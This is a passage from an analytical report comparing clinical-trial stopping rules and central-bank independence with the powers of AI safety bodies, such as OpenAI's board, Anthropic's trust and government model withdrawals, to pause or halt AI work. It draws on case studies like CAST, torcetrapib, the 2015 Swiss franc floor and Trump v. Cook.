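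Each time a committee checks the data, it risks another false alarm. If it applied the 1.96 threshold at each of five equally spaced looks, the chance of at least one false alarm would rise from 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. For five separate experiments, the chance would be about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵). The figure for one trial is lower because each look includes all the earlier patients, so the results tend to be similar. Simulations in *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* show the same problem, with false alarm rates above 8 per cent for two looks and above 11 per cent for four.

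The solution is to require stronger evidence at some or all of the looks. The table compares three well-known sets of boundaries for five equally spaced looks, each designed to keep the overall false-alarm rate at about 5 per cent.

| Look | Share of the data | Pocock | Peto | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2.41 | 3.29 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.41 | 3.29 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.63 |
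| 4 | 80% | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.41 | 1.96 | 2.04 |

The values correspond to the probability thresholds in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*. Pocock's method uses the same threshold throughout, which makes early stopping fairly easy but leaves a higher hurdle at the end. Peto's is very strict until the final analysis. The O'Brien–Fleming boundaries fall steadily. Their general form, given in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs*, makes each threshold inversely proportional to the square root of the information collected so far. With five equal looks, the threshold at look *k* is

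*u*ₖ = 2.04 × √(5/*k*)

The threshold at the first look is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. A useless treatment would produce a result that extreme only about once in 200,000 trials. By the last look the threshold is 2.04, hardly above the usual 1.96, so monitoring the trial throughout makes the final test only slightly stricter.

Allowing a trial to stop early also requires few extra patients. In the A/B testing simulations, adding one interim look with O'Brien–Fleming boundaries raised the maximum size of a 500-person group by less than 4 per cent, to between 502 and 519, depending on the design. A trial that stops early needs fewer people than one without interim looks.

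Later methods let a committee hold an extra meeting without abandoning its rule. They spread the 5 per cent over the course of the trial according to a formula. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that researchers can change the number and timing of the looks while the trial is running, as long as they specified the formula beforehand.

### Why harm needs less proof

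Stopping boundaries constrain a committee more when a treatment seems to work than when it seems to hurt people. The FDA says it is usually appropriate "to demand less proof of harm" than of benefit before stopping a trial early. If a committee wrongly stops a trial for benefit, doctors may give thousands of patients a drug that does nothing. If it waits for equally strong proof of harm, people in the trial may die in the meantime.

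Many harms also don't fit a boundary set in advance. A committee can plan to monitor the harms it expects, as researchers did for breast cancer in a large trial of hormone replacement therapy, but it can't choose a threshold for a side effect nobody has imagined. Some events are so unusual that a single case suggests the drug caused it. Others, such as heart attacks in older people, would happen anyway and become suspicious only when one group has more of them than the other.

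The committee also has to weigh harms against benefits, which is why the FDA wants it to see data on both. If a cancer drug appears to prolong life but may damage the heart, stopping the trial at the first sign of heart trouble could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The committee may then want a more precise estimate of the damage before it acts. It can also recommend a less drastic change, such as a lower dose, the exclusion of patients at special risk or a new warning to all participants.

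This leaves much to judgement, and repeated checks for harm produce false alarms just as repeated checks for benefit do. Sponsors still accept a partly vague trigger for stopping a trial, perhaps because the committee earns nothing from stopping the trial and has seen trial data that the sponsors have not.

### CAST, 1989

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested a treatment that many doctors already used. Heart attack survivors often have extra heartbeats, and those with many are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs could suppress the extra beats, and doctors reasonably expected them to save lives. A US government institute sponsored the trial, which began in 1987 to test that expectation. According to *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, the trial assigned patients to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo.

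In 1989, researchers stopped using encainide and flecainide in the trial after an interim analysis showed more deaths among patients taking the drugs than among those taking a placebo. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* reports that the comparison included 1,498 patients. All had suffered a heart attack between six days and two years before joining. In the final count, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

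A rough *z*-score shows how strong this evidence was. For two groups of nearly equal size, it is the difference between the numbers of deaths divided by the square root of their total:

(63 − 26) / √(63 + 26) ≈ 3.9

That would cross the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at any of five looks except the first. The drugs had suppressed the extra heartbeats as intended, so a doctor checking one patient's heart rhythm would have thought the treatment was working. Only a comparison of the two groups could reveal the deaths it was causing. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* recounts that the researchers continued with moricizine in a second trial, which also ended early because of excess deaths.

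The stop badly damaged the market for the two drugs, and encainide's manufacturer withdrew it from sale in 1991. But the decision to stop belonged to the trial's sponsor, a public agency with no sales to protect.

### Torcetrapib, 2006

Pfizer's torcetrapib is a harder test because the company had already spent about $800 million developing it. The drug raised HDL, often called good cholesterol. Its main trial, ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All took atorvastatin, an established cholesterol-lowering drug, and half also took torcetrapib.

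On Thursday 30 November 2006, Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, praised torcetrapib to investors as one of the most important new drugs of its generation. On Saturday the monitoring committee told the company that 82 patients taking torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer ended the trial and all development of the drug that day. On Monday Pfizer's shares fell by about 11 per cent, reducing its market value by roughly $21 billion.

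The same rough formula gives a *z*-score of about 2.7. That is strong evidence, but weaker than in CAST, and it would not have met the O'Brien–Fleming standard for benefit at the first or second of five analyses. Later data supported the decision: the final count was 93 deaths against 59.

The speech and the stop, two days apart, show how well the secrecy worked. Nobody at the top of Pfizer seems to have had a hint of the result, so nobody could lobby the committee, prepare the market or sell shares. The fall in the share price also shows that investors can lose money on a stop even when the rule behind it is published. They knew that a late-stage trial could fail on safety, but had evidently thought it unlikely. They accepted the loss and did not campaign seriously to restart the trial.

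Safety stops in drug trials still surprise investors. Shares in Xenon Pharmaceuticals fell by as much as 30 per cent on one morning in September 2026, after the company paused enrolment in trials of its leading drug because of neuropsychiatric side effects (Gardner, 2026, *Xenon shares fall following depression trial pause*). Two months later, Merck stopped three late-stage blood cancer trials because one study suggested that the drug's benefits might not outweigh its risks. This ended a programme Merck had acquired in a $2.7 billion takeover (Taylor, 2026, *Merck axes $2.7B BTK inhibitor program after seeing phase 3 data*). Investors in drug companies evidently accept this risk, although they still react to it.

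### CONVINCE, and a stop for commercial reasons

A monitoring committee can recommend that a trial end, but it cannot make the sponsor continue one. The CONVINCE trial compared a slow-release form of verapamil, a blood pressure drug, with two older and cheaper treatments. It enrolled 16,602 people and was supposed to continue until 2,024 of them had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of cardiovascular disease. The sponsor, Pharmacia, stopped it two years early for what the investigators called commercial reasons.

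By then only 729 people had suffered one of those events, 364 of them on verapamil and 365 on the older drugs. The counts are almost identical, but there were too few events to establish that the treatments were equally good, which was the trial's purpose. Pharmacia had not seen the results when it decided to stop paying for the trial, so it was not hiding an embarrassing finding.

Committees can recommend stopping a trial partly to save money. The FDA accepts stopping early for futility, when interim results suggest that a treatment is very unlikely to succeed, both to spare patients and to conserve resources. Pharmacia's decision, however, did not depend on the trial's results. In an editorial for the medical journal *JAMA*, Bruce Psaty and Drummond Rennie called the decision "a broken pact with researchers and patients".

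In this case the commercial party made the abrupt decision, and the people who had planned around the trial bore the consequences. More than 16,000 volunteers had accepted the risks and inconvenience of a study that could no longer answer its question. Monitoring committees offer patients little protection when a sponsor wants to withdraw, though they do protect them from a sponsor that wants to continue too long.

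### Whether early stops exaggerate

A trial that stops early for benefit probably makes the treatment look better than it is. Early estimates are unstable, as the FDA warns, because they rest on few patients, and a trial is more likely to cross a stopping boundary when chance has favoured the treatment. In the best-known study, from 2010, Dirk Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not stopped early. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was only 0.71 times that in the others. If the completed trials showed that a treatment cut deaths by 20 per cent, the stopped ones would typically show a cut of about 43 per cent. The gap was largest in trials with few events.

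Statisticians including Steven Goodman, Donald Berry and Janet Wittes replied that the comparison was unfair. Trials with lucky early results are more likely to stop, so the trials that run to completion understate the treatment's effect on average. The true effect lies somewhere between the averages of the two groups, they argued, and anyone combining the evidence should include both. Boris Freidlin and Edward Korn had found in 2009 that a well-designed trial overstates the effect very little if it stops after collecting at least half of its data.

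The O'Brien–Fleming boundaries help to explain both findings. Suppose a treatment really works and the trial is large enough that its expected final *z*-score is 3.24, which gives it about a 90 per cent chance of success. To stop at each look, the trial would have to show at least this multiple of the true effect:

| Look | Boundary | Smallest estimate that stops the trial, as a multiple of the true effect |
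|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.8 |

A stop at the first look would exaggerate the benefit at least threefold, but would happen in only about one trial in a thousand. From the third look onwards, a trial can cross the boundary with hardly any exaggeration. Critics are therefore right to distrust very early stops, but good boundaries make such stops rare, as defenders say. Trials with looser rules or no formal rule lack that protection.

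An exaggerated estimate matters less when a trial is stopped for harm. Doctors need to know how much good a drug does to weigh it against its cost and side effects, but a sponsor abandoning a drug needs to know only that it does more harm than good. The main risk is that an early run of bad luck ends work on a useful treatment. A safety body that orders an early stop should expect its first estimate of the danger to shrink as more evidence arrives, and a smaller estimate would not prove that the stop was a mistake.

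### The safety exception in trial contracts

Hospitals that take part in a trial hire staff and set aside clinics for it, so they want notice if it is going to end. Their contracts with sponsors commonly require notice, often thirty days, if either side wants to leave for ordinary reasons, but allow immediate termination to protect patients. The sponsor usually still pays for work already done and for costs the hospital cannot cancel.

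The AI suppliers' standard terms lack this safety exception, which covers the possibility that the product is dangerous even when used properly. A party can generally stop the trial if it reasonably believes patients are at risk, without having to prove it first.

A sponsor normally needs approval before it changes a trial's plan, but the FDA tells it to make the necessary changes as quickly as possible if patients face an imminent hazard. The ICH likewise requires prompt action against immediate hazards. It also expects the sponsor to document its agreements with hospitals, contractors and the monitoring committee before their work begins. The consent form should also explain to patients the foreseeable reasons their participation might end.

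The exception for immediate termination removes the notice period for the harmful activity but leaves the other obligations in place. Some drugs are dangerous to stop suddenly, and patients may need examinations for months afterwards. An AI company could draft its contracts the same way, for instance by reserving the right to shut down a model at once while still having to help customers move to another one.

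### Where the comparison fails

A trial is designed to answer one main question, with a control group for comparison. CAST's committee could compare 63 deaths on the drugs with 26 on the placebo because patients had been assigned at random. A committee overseeing an AI model usually has no control group. If attacks on computer networks rise after a release, it has to work out how many would have happened anyway. It may also be looking for several very different dangers at once, some of which have never occurred.

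Trials also have a planned end, so an early stop brings forward a date that hospitals and investors already expected. A popular AI model has no such date, and its customers may build more on it every month. Monitoring without an end date would also make the statistics harder. A committee that kept checking indefinitely against the 1.96 threshold would eventually raise a false alarm about a safe product, so it would need boundaries that allow for an unlimited number of looks.

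Torcetrapib had never been on sale, so few people outside the trial depended on it. Even in CAST, where two of the drugs were already on the market, the committee could recommend stopping only the trial, and removing the drugs from pharmacies was up to their manufacturers and the FDA. Data monitoring committees therefore provide little evidence about how partners would respond if an advisory body tried to halt a product already earning large sums.

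Regulators also give the committees much of their influence. The FDA strongly recommends a committee when patients risk death or serious illness, though it requires one only for certain emergency research on patients who cannot consent. A drug company also needs the FDA's permission to sell its product. It must tell the agency when it ends a trial over safety, and the agency may ask for the committee's records after the trial. A company that ignored a committee's warning could lose the approval it ran the trial to get. In most countries an AI company can release a model without a regulator's permission, so it risks much less by overruling its own advisers.

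## Central banks

Unlike a clinical trial's monitoring board, which can only advise, a central bank carries out its own decisions. It issues a country's money and sets the interest rate that influences what everyone else pays to borrow, mainly to keep inflation low. It can change that rate or abandon an exchange-rate policy within minutes, without having to warn the investors, banks and exporters who have planned around the existing policy. The main threat to its independence is politicians, who often want cheaper borrowing.

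### Protection from dismissal and instruction

A central bank is independent if politicians cannot tell its leaders what to decide or dismiss them over decisions they dislike. The seven governors of the US Federal Reserve serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only "for cause". The Fed also sets its own budget. Directors and trustees responsible for AI safety have weaker protection. Anthropic's trustees, for example, serve one-year terms.

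A central bank can be independent without choosing its own goal. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England sets the interest rate to meet it. Economists call this "instrument independence".

The argument for keeping politicians from controlling money is older than the US Constitution. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a ruling on the president's power to dismiss a Fed governor, recounts that Congress printed so much money during the Revolutionary War that the currency became almost worthless. Congress then chartered a bank whose directors answered only to private stockholders. In 1790, Alexander Hamilton argued that a national bank also needed private directors, because the mere suspicion of political manipulation would "continually corrode the vitals of the credit of the Bank".

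Investors still worry about that. Someone who lends money for ten years at 4 per cent loses heavily if inflation rises to 8 per cent, so lenders charge more when they expect a government to push for low interest rates. In March 2021 Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, dismissed the head of the central bank two days after the bank had raised its main rate from 17 to 19 per cent. The lira fell by as much as 15 per cent when markets reopened. Under the next governor, the bank cut rates while inflation was rising, and by October 2022 official inflation had passed 85 per cent. World energy prices contributed, but few other countries had inflation that high.

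### Why discretion leads to inflation

Even a well-meaning central bank may produce too much inflation if it can always decide afresh. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made this argument in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed it in 1983. In a standard version of their model, the bank tries to minimise the loss

*L* = π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²

where π is inflation, *y* is output compared with its normal level, and *k* is how far above normal the bank would like output to be, all in percentage points. The weight λ measures how much the bank cares about output compared with inflation. Output follows

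*y* = π − πᵉ + *z*

where πᵉ is the inflation people expected and *z* is a shock, such as a bad harvest, that averages zero. Only unexpected inflation raises output. If prices rise faster than workers assumed when they agreed their wages, labour becomes cheaper for firms, which then hire more people.

People form their expectations first. The shock then arrives, and the bank chooses inflation after seeing it. Taking πᵉ as fixed, the bank's best choice is

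π = λ(πᵉ + *k* − *z*) / (1 + λ)

Suppose λ is 0.5, *k* is 2 and there is no shock. If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the bank's best choice would be 0.67 points, so it would break the promise. If people learned to expect 0.67, it would choose 0.89. The process settles only when people expect what the bank will actually do on average. Setting average inflation equal to πᵉ in the equation gives

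πᵉ = λ*k*

which is 1 point in this example. Output is no higher on average than it would have been with zero inflation, because people saw the inflation coming. The bank would do better if it could make a promise that it was unable to break.

Kenneth Rogoff proposed a different solution in 1985, which was to appoint a central banker who cares less about output than the public does. Substituting the expected value back into the bank's choice gives

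π = λ*k* − λ*z* / (1 + λ)

*y* = *z* / (1 + λ)

so the same weight λ determines both average inflation and how much of each shock the bank offsets.

| | Ordinary bank (λ = 0.5) | Stricter bank (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Average inflation | 1 point | 0.2 points |
| Share of a shock the bank offsets | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Share of a shock that reaches output | 0.67 | 0.91 |

A bad shock of 3 points would reduce output by 2 points under the ordinary bank and by about 2.7 under the stricter one. If the public's weight on output is 0.5, it is better off with the stricter bank only when the standard deviation of shocks, or their typical size, is below about 3.3 points. Above that, the harm from the weaker response to shocks outweighs the benefit of lower inflation.

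Alan Blinder, an economist who was vice-chair of the Fed in the 1990s, disputed the model's assumption that central bankers try to push output above normal. In his experience they did not, which in the model means that *k* is zero and the inflation bias disappears without a stricter banker. His objection counts against the model as a description of the Fed, but less against legal independence, because politicians facing an election may have a much larger *k* than central bankers.

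### A rule with a costly exit

In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed the simplest form of escape clause, which was to appoint a strict central banker but let the government override the bank if it accepted a fixed penalty. The penalty has to be high enough that the government accepts the bank's decisions in normal times and low enough that it would override them in an extreme crisis.

The model shows when the government would use it. If the bank chooses inflation π_b and the government would prefer π_g, accepting the bank's choice costs the government an extra

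(1 + λ)(π_g − π_b)²

where λ is the government's own weight on output. With a weight of 0.5 and an override cost of 1.5, the government would intervene only if its preferred inflation rate differed from the bank's by more than 1 point.

Suppose people expect inflation of about 0.2 points and a mild bad shock of 1 point arrives. The government would like inflation of 1.07 and the stricter bank chooses 0.29. The gap of 0.78 is too small to justify the cost of an override, so the bank's choice stands. After a shock of 6 points, the government would want 2.73 and the bank 0.75, a gap of almost 2 points. The government would override the bank at 0.75, so the bank chooses 1.73 instead, which is just high enough to make an override not worth its cost. People would expect slightly more than 0.2 on average, because they know the bank will sometimes allow higher inflation to avoid an override.

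In Lohmann's model, therefore, the government never has to override the bank. The threat of an override changes the bank's behaviour only in extreme cases. An outsider who saw only that the government had never used the override might wrongly conclude that it had no effect.

Under the Bank of England Act 1998, the Treasury can give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. It must put the order before Parliament, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both houses approve it. The Treasury can act before Parliament approves, but it must act openly, so a government that used the power to win an election would have to explain to lenders why the circumstances were extreme. No government has used the power, even in the 2008 financial crisis or the pandemic.

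The clause sets out a precise procedure but leaves the trigger vague. A vague trigger may suit emergencies better than a numerical threshold, since nobody in 1998 could have listed the crises to come. Investors cannot be sure when the Treasury might act, but they know that it cannot do so secretly or for long on its own authority.

### The Swiss franc in January 2015

In September 2011, the Swiss National Bank (SNB) set a minimum exchange rate of 1.20 francs per euro, a promise it later broke deliberately. Frightened investors were moving money into Switzerland, and the rising franc was hurting exporters. The SNB said it would defend the minimum rate with "the utmost determination" by buying foreign currency in unlimited quantities. It could keep this promise for a long time because it creates the francs it sells.

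The SNB repeated its commitment on 18 December 2014, when it announced negative interest rates. On 12 January 2015 its vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, told Swiss television that the floor must remain the cornerstone of the bank's policy. Three days later, the SNB abolished the floor and cut its interest rate from −0.25 to −0.75 per cent.

Within minutes the euro fell as low as about 0.85 francs on some trading systems, then settled near 1 franc. Swiss shares lost almost 9 per cent that day. Christine Lagarde, who ran the International Monetary Fund, said in a television interview that it was "a bit surprising" that the SNB's chairman, Thomas Jordan, had not contacted her.

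Currency brokers suffered badly because they let customers trade with mostly borrowed money. A customer might have put down 2,400 francs to buy 100,000 euros at 1.20 francs each, expecting the floor to hold. If the broker could sell those euros only at 1.00 franc, the customer lost 20,000 francs and owed the broker 17,600. Many customers had set automatic orders to sell if the euro fell slightly, but for a while there were hardly any buyers. Customers of the American broker FXCM owed it about $225 million, and it survived with a $300 million rescue loan. The British arm of Alpari, another broker, became insolvent.

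The SNB had a very strong reason for secrecy. If it had announced that the floor would end in a month, holders of euros would have tried to exchange them at 1.20 francs each before the deadline, and the SNB would have had to buy them all. Even a hint could have started the rush. Jordan said that a central bank leaving such a policy had to take markets by surprise.

Danthine's assurance is harder to defend. He could have declined to comment, but after years of firm statements, traders would have read silence as a warning. Clinical trial committees avoid this problem by sending the same bland message after almost every meeting, whatever they have seen. The SNB could not do the same because the floor worked only while people believed in it. It therefore had to keep reassuring people until it dropped the floor, and those who trusted it most lost the most money.

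Economists have mostly debated whether the SNB had to give up the floor at all. By the end of 2014 it held foreign currency worth roughly three-quarters of a year's Swiss output. Danthine said afterwards that defending the floor would have required about 100 billion francs in January alone. The European Central Bank was also about to start large bond purchases that would weaken the euro. Manuel Amador and colleagues (2016) modelled the decision as a "reverse speculative attack". In an ordinary attack, a central bank runs out of foreign currency and can no longer support its own. They argued that the SNB gave up the floor because it feared future losses on the foreign currency it was accumulating. Critics replied that a central bank can bear such losses because it can always create money to pay its debts. The SNB lost about 23 billion francs in 2015 and kept functioning normally.

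The Swiss economy coped better than many exporters had predicted. Growth slowed and consumer prices fell by about 1 per cent in 2015, but the country avoided a deep recession. Raphael Auer, Ariel Burstein and Sarah Lein (2021) found that prices fell for imported goods and for Swiss products competing with them, so shoppers' gains offset some of the exporters' losses.

The SNB never restored the floor, Parliament did not reduce the bank's powers, and Jordan remained chairman until 2024. However, the SNB would probably find it harder to make a similar promise again, because traders would remember how this one ended.

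### The Federal Reserve in March 2020

The Fed also made emergency rate cuts outside its normal timetable at the start of the pandemic, but it broke no promise by doing so. Its rate-setting committee usually meets eight times a year on published dates, which investors plan around, but no law stops it from acting between meetings.

On Friday 28 February 2020 the Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, said in a short statement that the new coronavirus posed "evolving risks" and that the Fed would act as appropriate. The following Tuesday the committee cut its rate by half a point, its first cut between scheduled meetings since 2008. On Sunday 15 March, two days before its next meeting was due to start, it cut the rate by another full point, to between 0 and 0.25 per cent, and promised to buy at least $700 billion of government and mortgage bonds. Loretta Mester, head of the Cleveland Fed, voted against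 the Sunday cut because she preferred a smaller one.

Neither cut calmed investors. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell by almost 3 per cent on the day of the first and by 12 per cent on the Monday after the second, its worst day since 1987. Some investors may have inferred from the Fed's sudden action that it knew something terrible. Any such effect is impossible to separate from that of the virus, because governments were closing schools and borders in the same days. Share prices began to recover after 23 March, when the Fed removed the limit on its bond purchases and announced new lending programmes.

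The cuts hurt savers and banks that earned interest at variable rates, yet nobody seriously tried to make the Fed reverse them. Everyone could see the disaster, and most borrowers benefited. Private contracts also make this kind of surprise easier to bear. A typical variable-rate loan charges a market rate plus a fixed margin, so a Fed cut lowers the borrower's interest without anyone breaching or renegotiating the contract.

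The Fed had promised to respond to events, while the SNB had promised a minimum exchange rate. Both surprised the markets, but the Fed had never ruled out the action it took. A body that expects to need sudden action therefore does less damage if it promises a way of deciding rather than a result. The SNB did not have that option in 2011, because only a guaranteed result would stop the franc from rising.

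### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025 President Donald Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, the first such attempt in the institution's 111-year history. Trump had been pressing the Fed to lower interest rates. On 20 August the housing regulator William Pulte posted a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. It alleged that in 2021, before she joined the Fed, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump wrote on social media that she "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August he declared that he had fired her. The dismissal letter, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors*, presented her removal as part of the president's duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

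Cook sued, and on 9 September a federal judge ruled that she could stay in her post during the case, according to the Associated Press' *Trump fails in bid to fire Lisa Cook* (2025). The appeals court left that order in force. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the Washington court's ruling against Anthropic a year later, dissented. He thought "for cause" required only some reference to a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence.

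On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court sided with Cook by five votes to four. The government had made three main arguments:

- Courts could not review the president's judgement that there was cause.
- If they could, almost any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity was enough.
- Even a governor whom the president had dismissed unlawfully could not stay in office while the courts considered the case, and might at most receive back pay later.

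Chief Justice John Roberts rejected all three, because accepting any one of them would have let presidents dismiss governors at will. He wrote that without a substantial threshold for cause, any past misstep could become a pretext for dismissal. Governors would know this, and it would weigh on their votes. A count of dismissals would miss this loss of independence, because governors who give in to avoid dismissal keep their jobs.

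However, the Court decided only that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It did not define "cause" exactly, but said that much would depend on how serious the misconduct was and how closely it related to a governor's duties. It rejected Cook's definition, which excluded anything she had done privately before taking office. She had asked for a chance to answer the accusations before anyone acted on them, which is roughly what OpenAI's directors failed to give Sam Altman in 2023.

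On the same day, the Court ruled that presidents can dismiss the heads of other independent agencies at will, despite laws that require cause, as Fortune (2026) reported. The Fed's exception rests largely on its history. Roberts traced the Fed's independence to the national banks of the founding era, an argument a new safety regulator could not make.

Roberts also noted that nothing prevented Trump from "trying again" with proper notice, according to Fortune (2026). Trump promptly tried again. A White House aide, Dan Scavino, wrote to Cook on 5 August and gave her until 26 August to respond, Real Estate News (2026) reported. Only one president, William Howard Taft, has completed a removal for cause, according to *To fire Cook from the Fed, Trump looks to channel Taft* (Campbell, 2026).

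On the last day, Cook's lawyers answered that any mistake in the forms was "an entirely inadvertent oversight". They wrote that she had first asked the lender about a mortgage for a holiday home, had described the property elsewhere as a second home, and had told the lender nothing about moving. They also cited press reports that Trump and several cabinet members had made questionable claims about their own main residences (Irwin, 2026, *Fed governor Lisa Cook*). If the documents are as the lawyers describe them, they are good evidence against deliberate fraud, though carelessness might still count as cause for removal.

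The Fed kept its freedom to act in the meantime. It raised its main rate by a quarter of a point in September, and at the end of that month Cook said inflation had been "too high for too long", according to *Fed's Cook* (Saphir, 2026). She was still in office on 20 November, when she gave a conference address that the Fed published as *Speech by Governor Cook on the U.S. economy in global context* (2026). But the order protecting her is temporary. If Trump dismisses her again after considering her reply, the courts will have to decide what the Supreme Court left open.

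### Whether independence lowers inflation

The best-known evidence comes from Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, who compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks, such as Germany and Switzerland, had lower and steadier inflation. They did not have slower growth or higher unemployment, so low inflation did not seem to harm their economies. That fits the prediction that discretion raises inflation without raising average output. It fits less well with the prediction that shocks affect output more under a stricter bank.

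Sixteen countries are too few to rule out other explanations. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that banks and other financial firms, which tend to dislike inflation, caused both central bank independence and low inflation. Where they were politically strong, they secured an independent central bank and supported it when it raised rates. If he was right, copying Germany's law into a country without such a lobby would do little to lower inflation. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little once they took account of public debt, openness to trade and past inflation. Japan had low inflation from the late 1970s even though its central bank was legally subordinate to the finance ministry until 1998.

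Legal rules are also a poor guide to behaviour in some countries. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) compared central bank laws in 72 countries and found that legal independence was associated with low inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often the governor changed was a better predictor of inflation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a governor who is forced out one year into an eight-year term has formal authority but little real authority. High turnover may partly result from inflation, since governments also dismiss governors who have failed to control it.

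Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) combined 59 studies of central bank independence and inflation. They found signs that journals had favoured papers reporting a strong link, but after correcting for this they still found a real association between independence and lower inflation. Independence does not guarantee low inflation, however. After the pandemic, inflation passed 9 per cent in the United States in June 2022 and 10 per cent in the euro area that autumn, under two of the most independent central banks in the world. An independent central bank can raise rates against a government's wishes, but it can still misjudge when to do so.

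Some critics accept that central bank independence reduces inflation but object to it on democratic grounds. Interest rates affect who has a job and who can afford a home, and voters cannot remove the people who set rates. In Britain, elected politicians choose the inflation target and can publicly override the Bank, which partly meets this objection. In the United States, Congress can change the law, but that is slower.

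### Power that comes from statute

A central bank's right to act suddenly comes from legislation, so investors can't negotiate it away. Microsoft could obtain changes to a clause in its contract with OpenAI because OpenAI wanted something in return, but a bondholder has nothing comparable to offer the Fed. Anyone who wants to weaken the Fed's power has to persuade Congress, or a court to accept the removal of the Fed's governors.

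Central banks also have no contractual duty to warn the people they surprise. FXCM had only the SNB's public statements that the floor would last, not an agreement, and its customers had borrowed at their own risk to bet on those statements. A business that buys access to an AI model, by contrast, has signed terms and paid for a service. Even if those terms let the supplier suspend the service, the business can refuse to renew or demand better terms next time.

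Central banks are also unusually hard to defund. The SNB could survive a loss of 23 billion francs because it issues the currency in which it pays its bills, and the Fed finances itself mainly from interest on the bonds it owns. A Swiss watchmaker who was furious with the SNB in 2015 still had to pay wages and taxes in francs, whereas an AI company depends on partners who can move to a rival.

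## What separates the powers that lasted from those that did not

The table compares the eight cases, with each power's results on the three tests of survival in the last column.

| Case | Who acted | What stopped | Notice to partners | Legal source | Partners' means of retaliation | In documents / used / stood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's dismissal | OpenAI's board | The chief executive's tenure | Minutes, to Microsoft only | A charity's governing rules | Hiring the staff | Yes / yes / no |
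| AGI clause | Nobody | Nothing | None required until 2025 | Private contract | Blocking OpenAI's restructuring | No / unclear / untested |
| OpenAI's delays and training pauses | Safety committee (releases); executives (training) | Unreleased work | None known | Agreement with California (committee); ordinary management authority (executives) | Weak, since service continued | Yes / yes / yes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | US government | Two models in service | None to customers | Export control law | Moving to a rival | Yes / yes / yes, until a repair |
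| Pentagon dispute | Anthropic's executives | Two military uses | Limits stated from the start | Contract terms | Exclusion from defence work | Yes / yes / yes, but the customer left |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trustees, who appointed directors | Nothing | Not applicable | Company charter and trust agreement | Loans and computing contracts | Yes / appointments only / untested |
| Clinical trials | Monitoring committees advised; sponsors decided | Drug trials | None, but the rules were known | Trial charters, with regulators behind them | Sponsors can reject the advice | Yes / yes / yes |
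| Central banks | Swiss National Bank; Federal Reserve | An exchange-rate floor; the existing interest rate | None | Statute | Almost none, though politicians may try to dismiss governors | Yes / yes / yes |

Most of these powers survived, but few faced a commercial partner prepared to help undo a decision. A safety body inside an AI company acted abruptly against such a partner only once, in November 2023, and it lost. Anthropic's executives held out against the Pentagon, but they had announced their limits long before.

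### Six possible explanations

A precise trigger, known in advance, probably makes partners more willing to tolerate a stop only if it measures the danger. In clinical trials, sponsors agree before the trial begins to stopping boundaries based on measures such as the number of deaths. The AGI clause also had an unusually precise test, but it measured profit, and the clause is now gone. A numerical trigger is not always necessary, since the Federal Reserve cut rates in March 2020 without one.

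Giving reasons matters most to a body that needs voluntary cooperation. OpenAI's directors gave employees one phrase about candour and lost their support. By Anthropic's account, the US government also explained very little on 12 June 2026, but its order held because it could threaten criminal penalties. Even a full explanation may fail, as it did with Murati.

Legal backing fits the cases in the table better. When an abrupt decision stood even though the people it hurt had good reason to resist, public law backed it, either directly or through a regulator. Private arrangements were less durable. OpenAI and Microsoft negotiated away the AGI clause, and Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause training. The trust still has its powers, but nobody has tested them against a determined opponent.

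Legal power still does not guarantee that its holder will act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and in 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend. The public bodies in the table also do not rely on commercial partners for money, so these cases cannot separate the effect of law from that of financial independence.

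A product is easier to delay or withdraw before many customers depend on it. OpenAI's committee delayed models that nobody outside was using, and Fable 5 had been public for three days. Two older withdrawals also came early. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note in *Deployment Corrections* that Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a science model that invented facts, after three days, before many other products relied on either. They expect companies to become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more on each one.

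An early stop usually leaves customers with an alternative, as Fable 5's customers had Opus 4.8, so it is hard to tell whether the timing or the alternative made the difference. Neither explains why Altman returned, since his dismissal interrupted nobody's service, or why the Swiss decision stood even though businesses had relied on the exchange-rate floor for more than three years.

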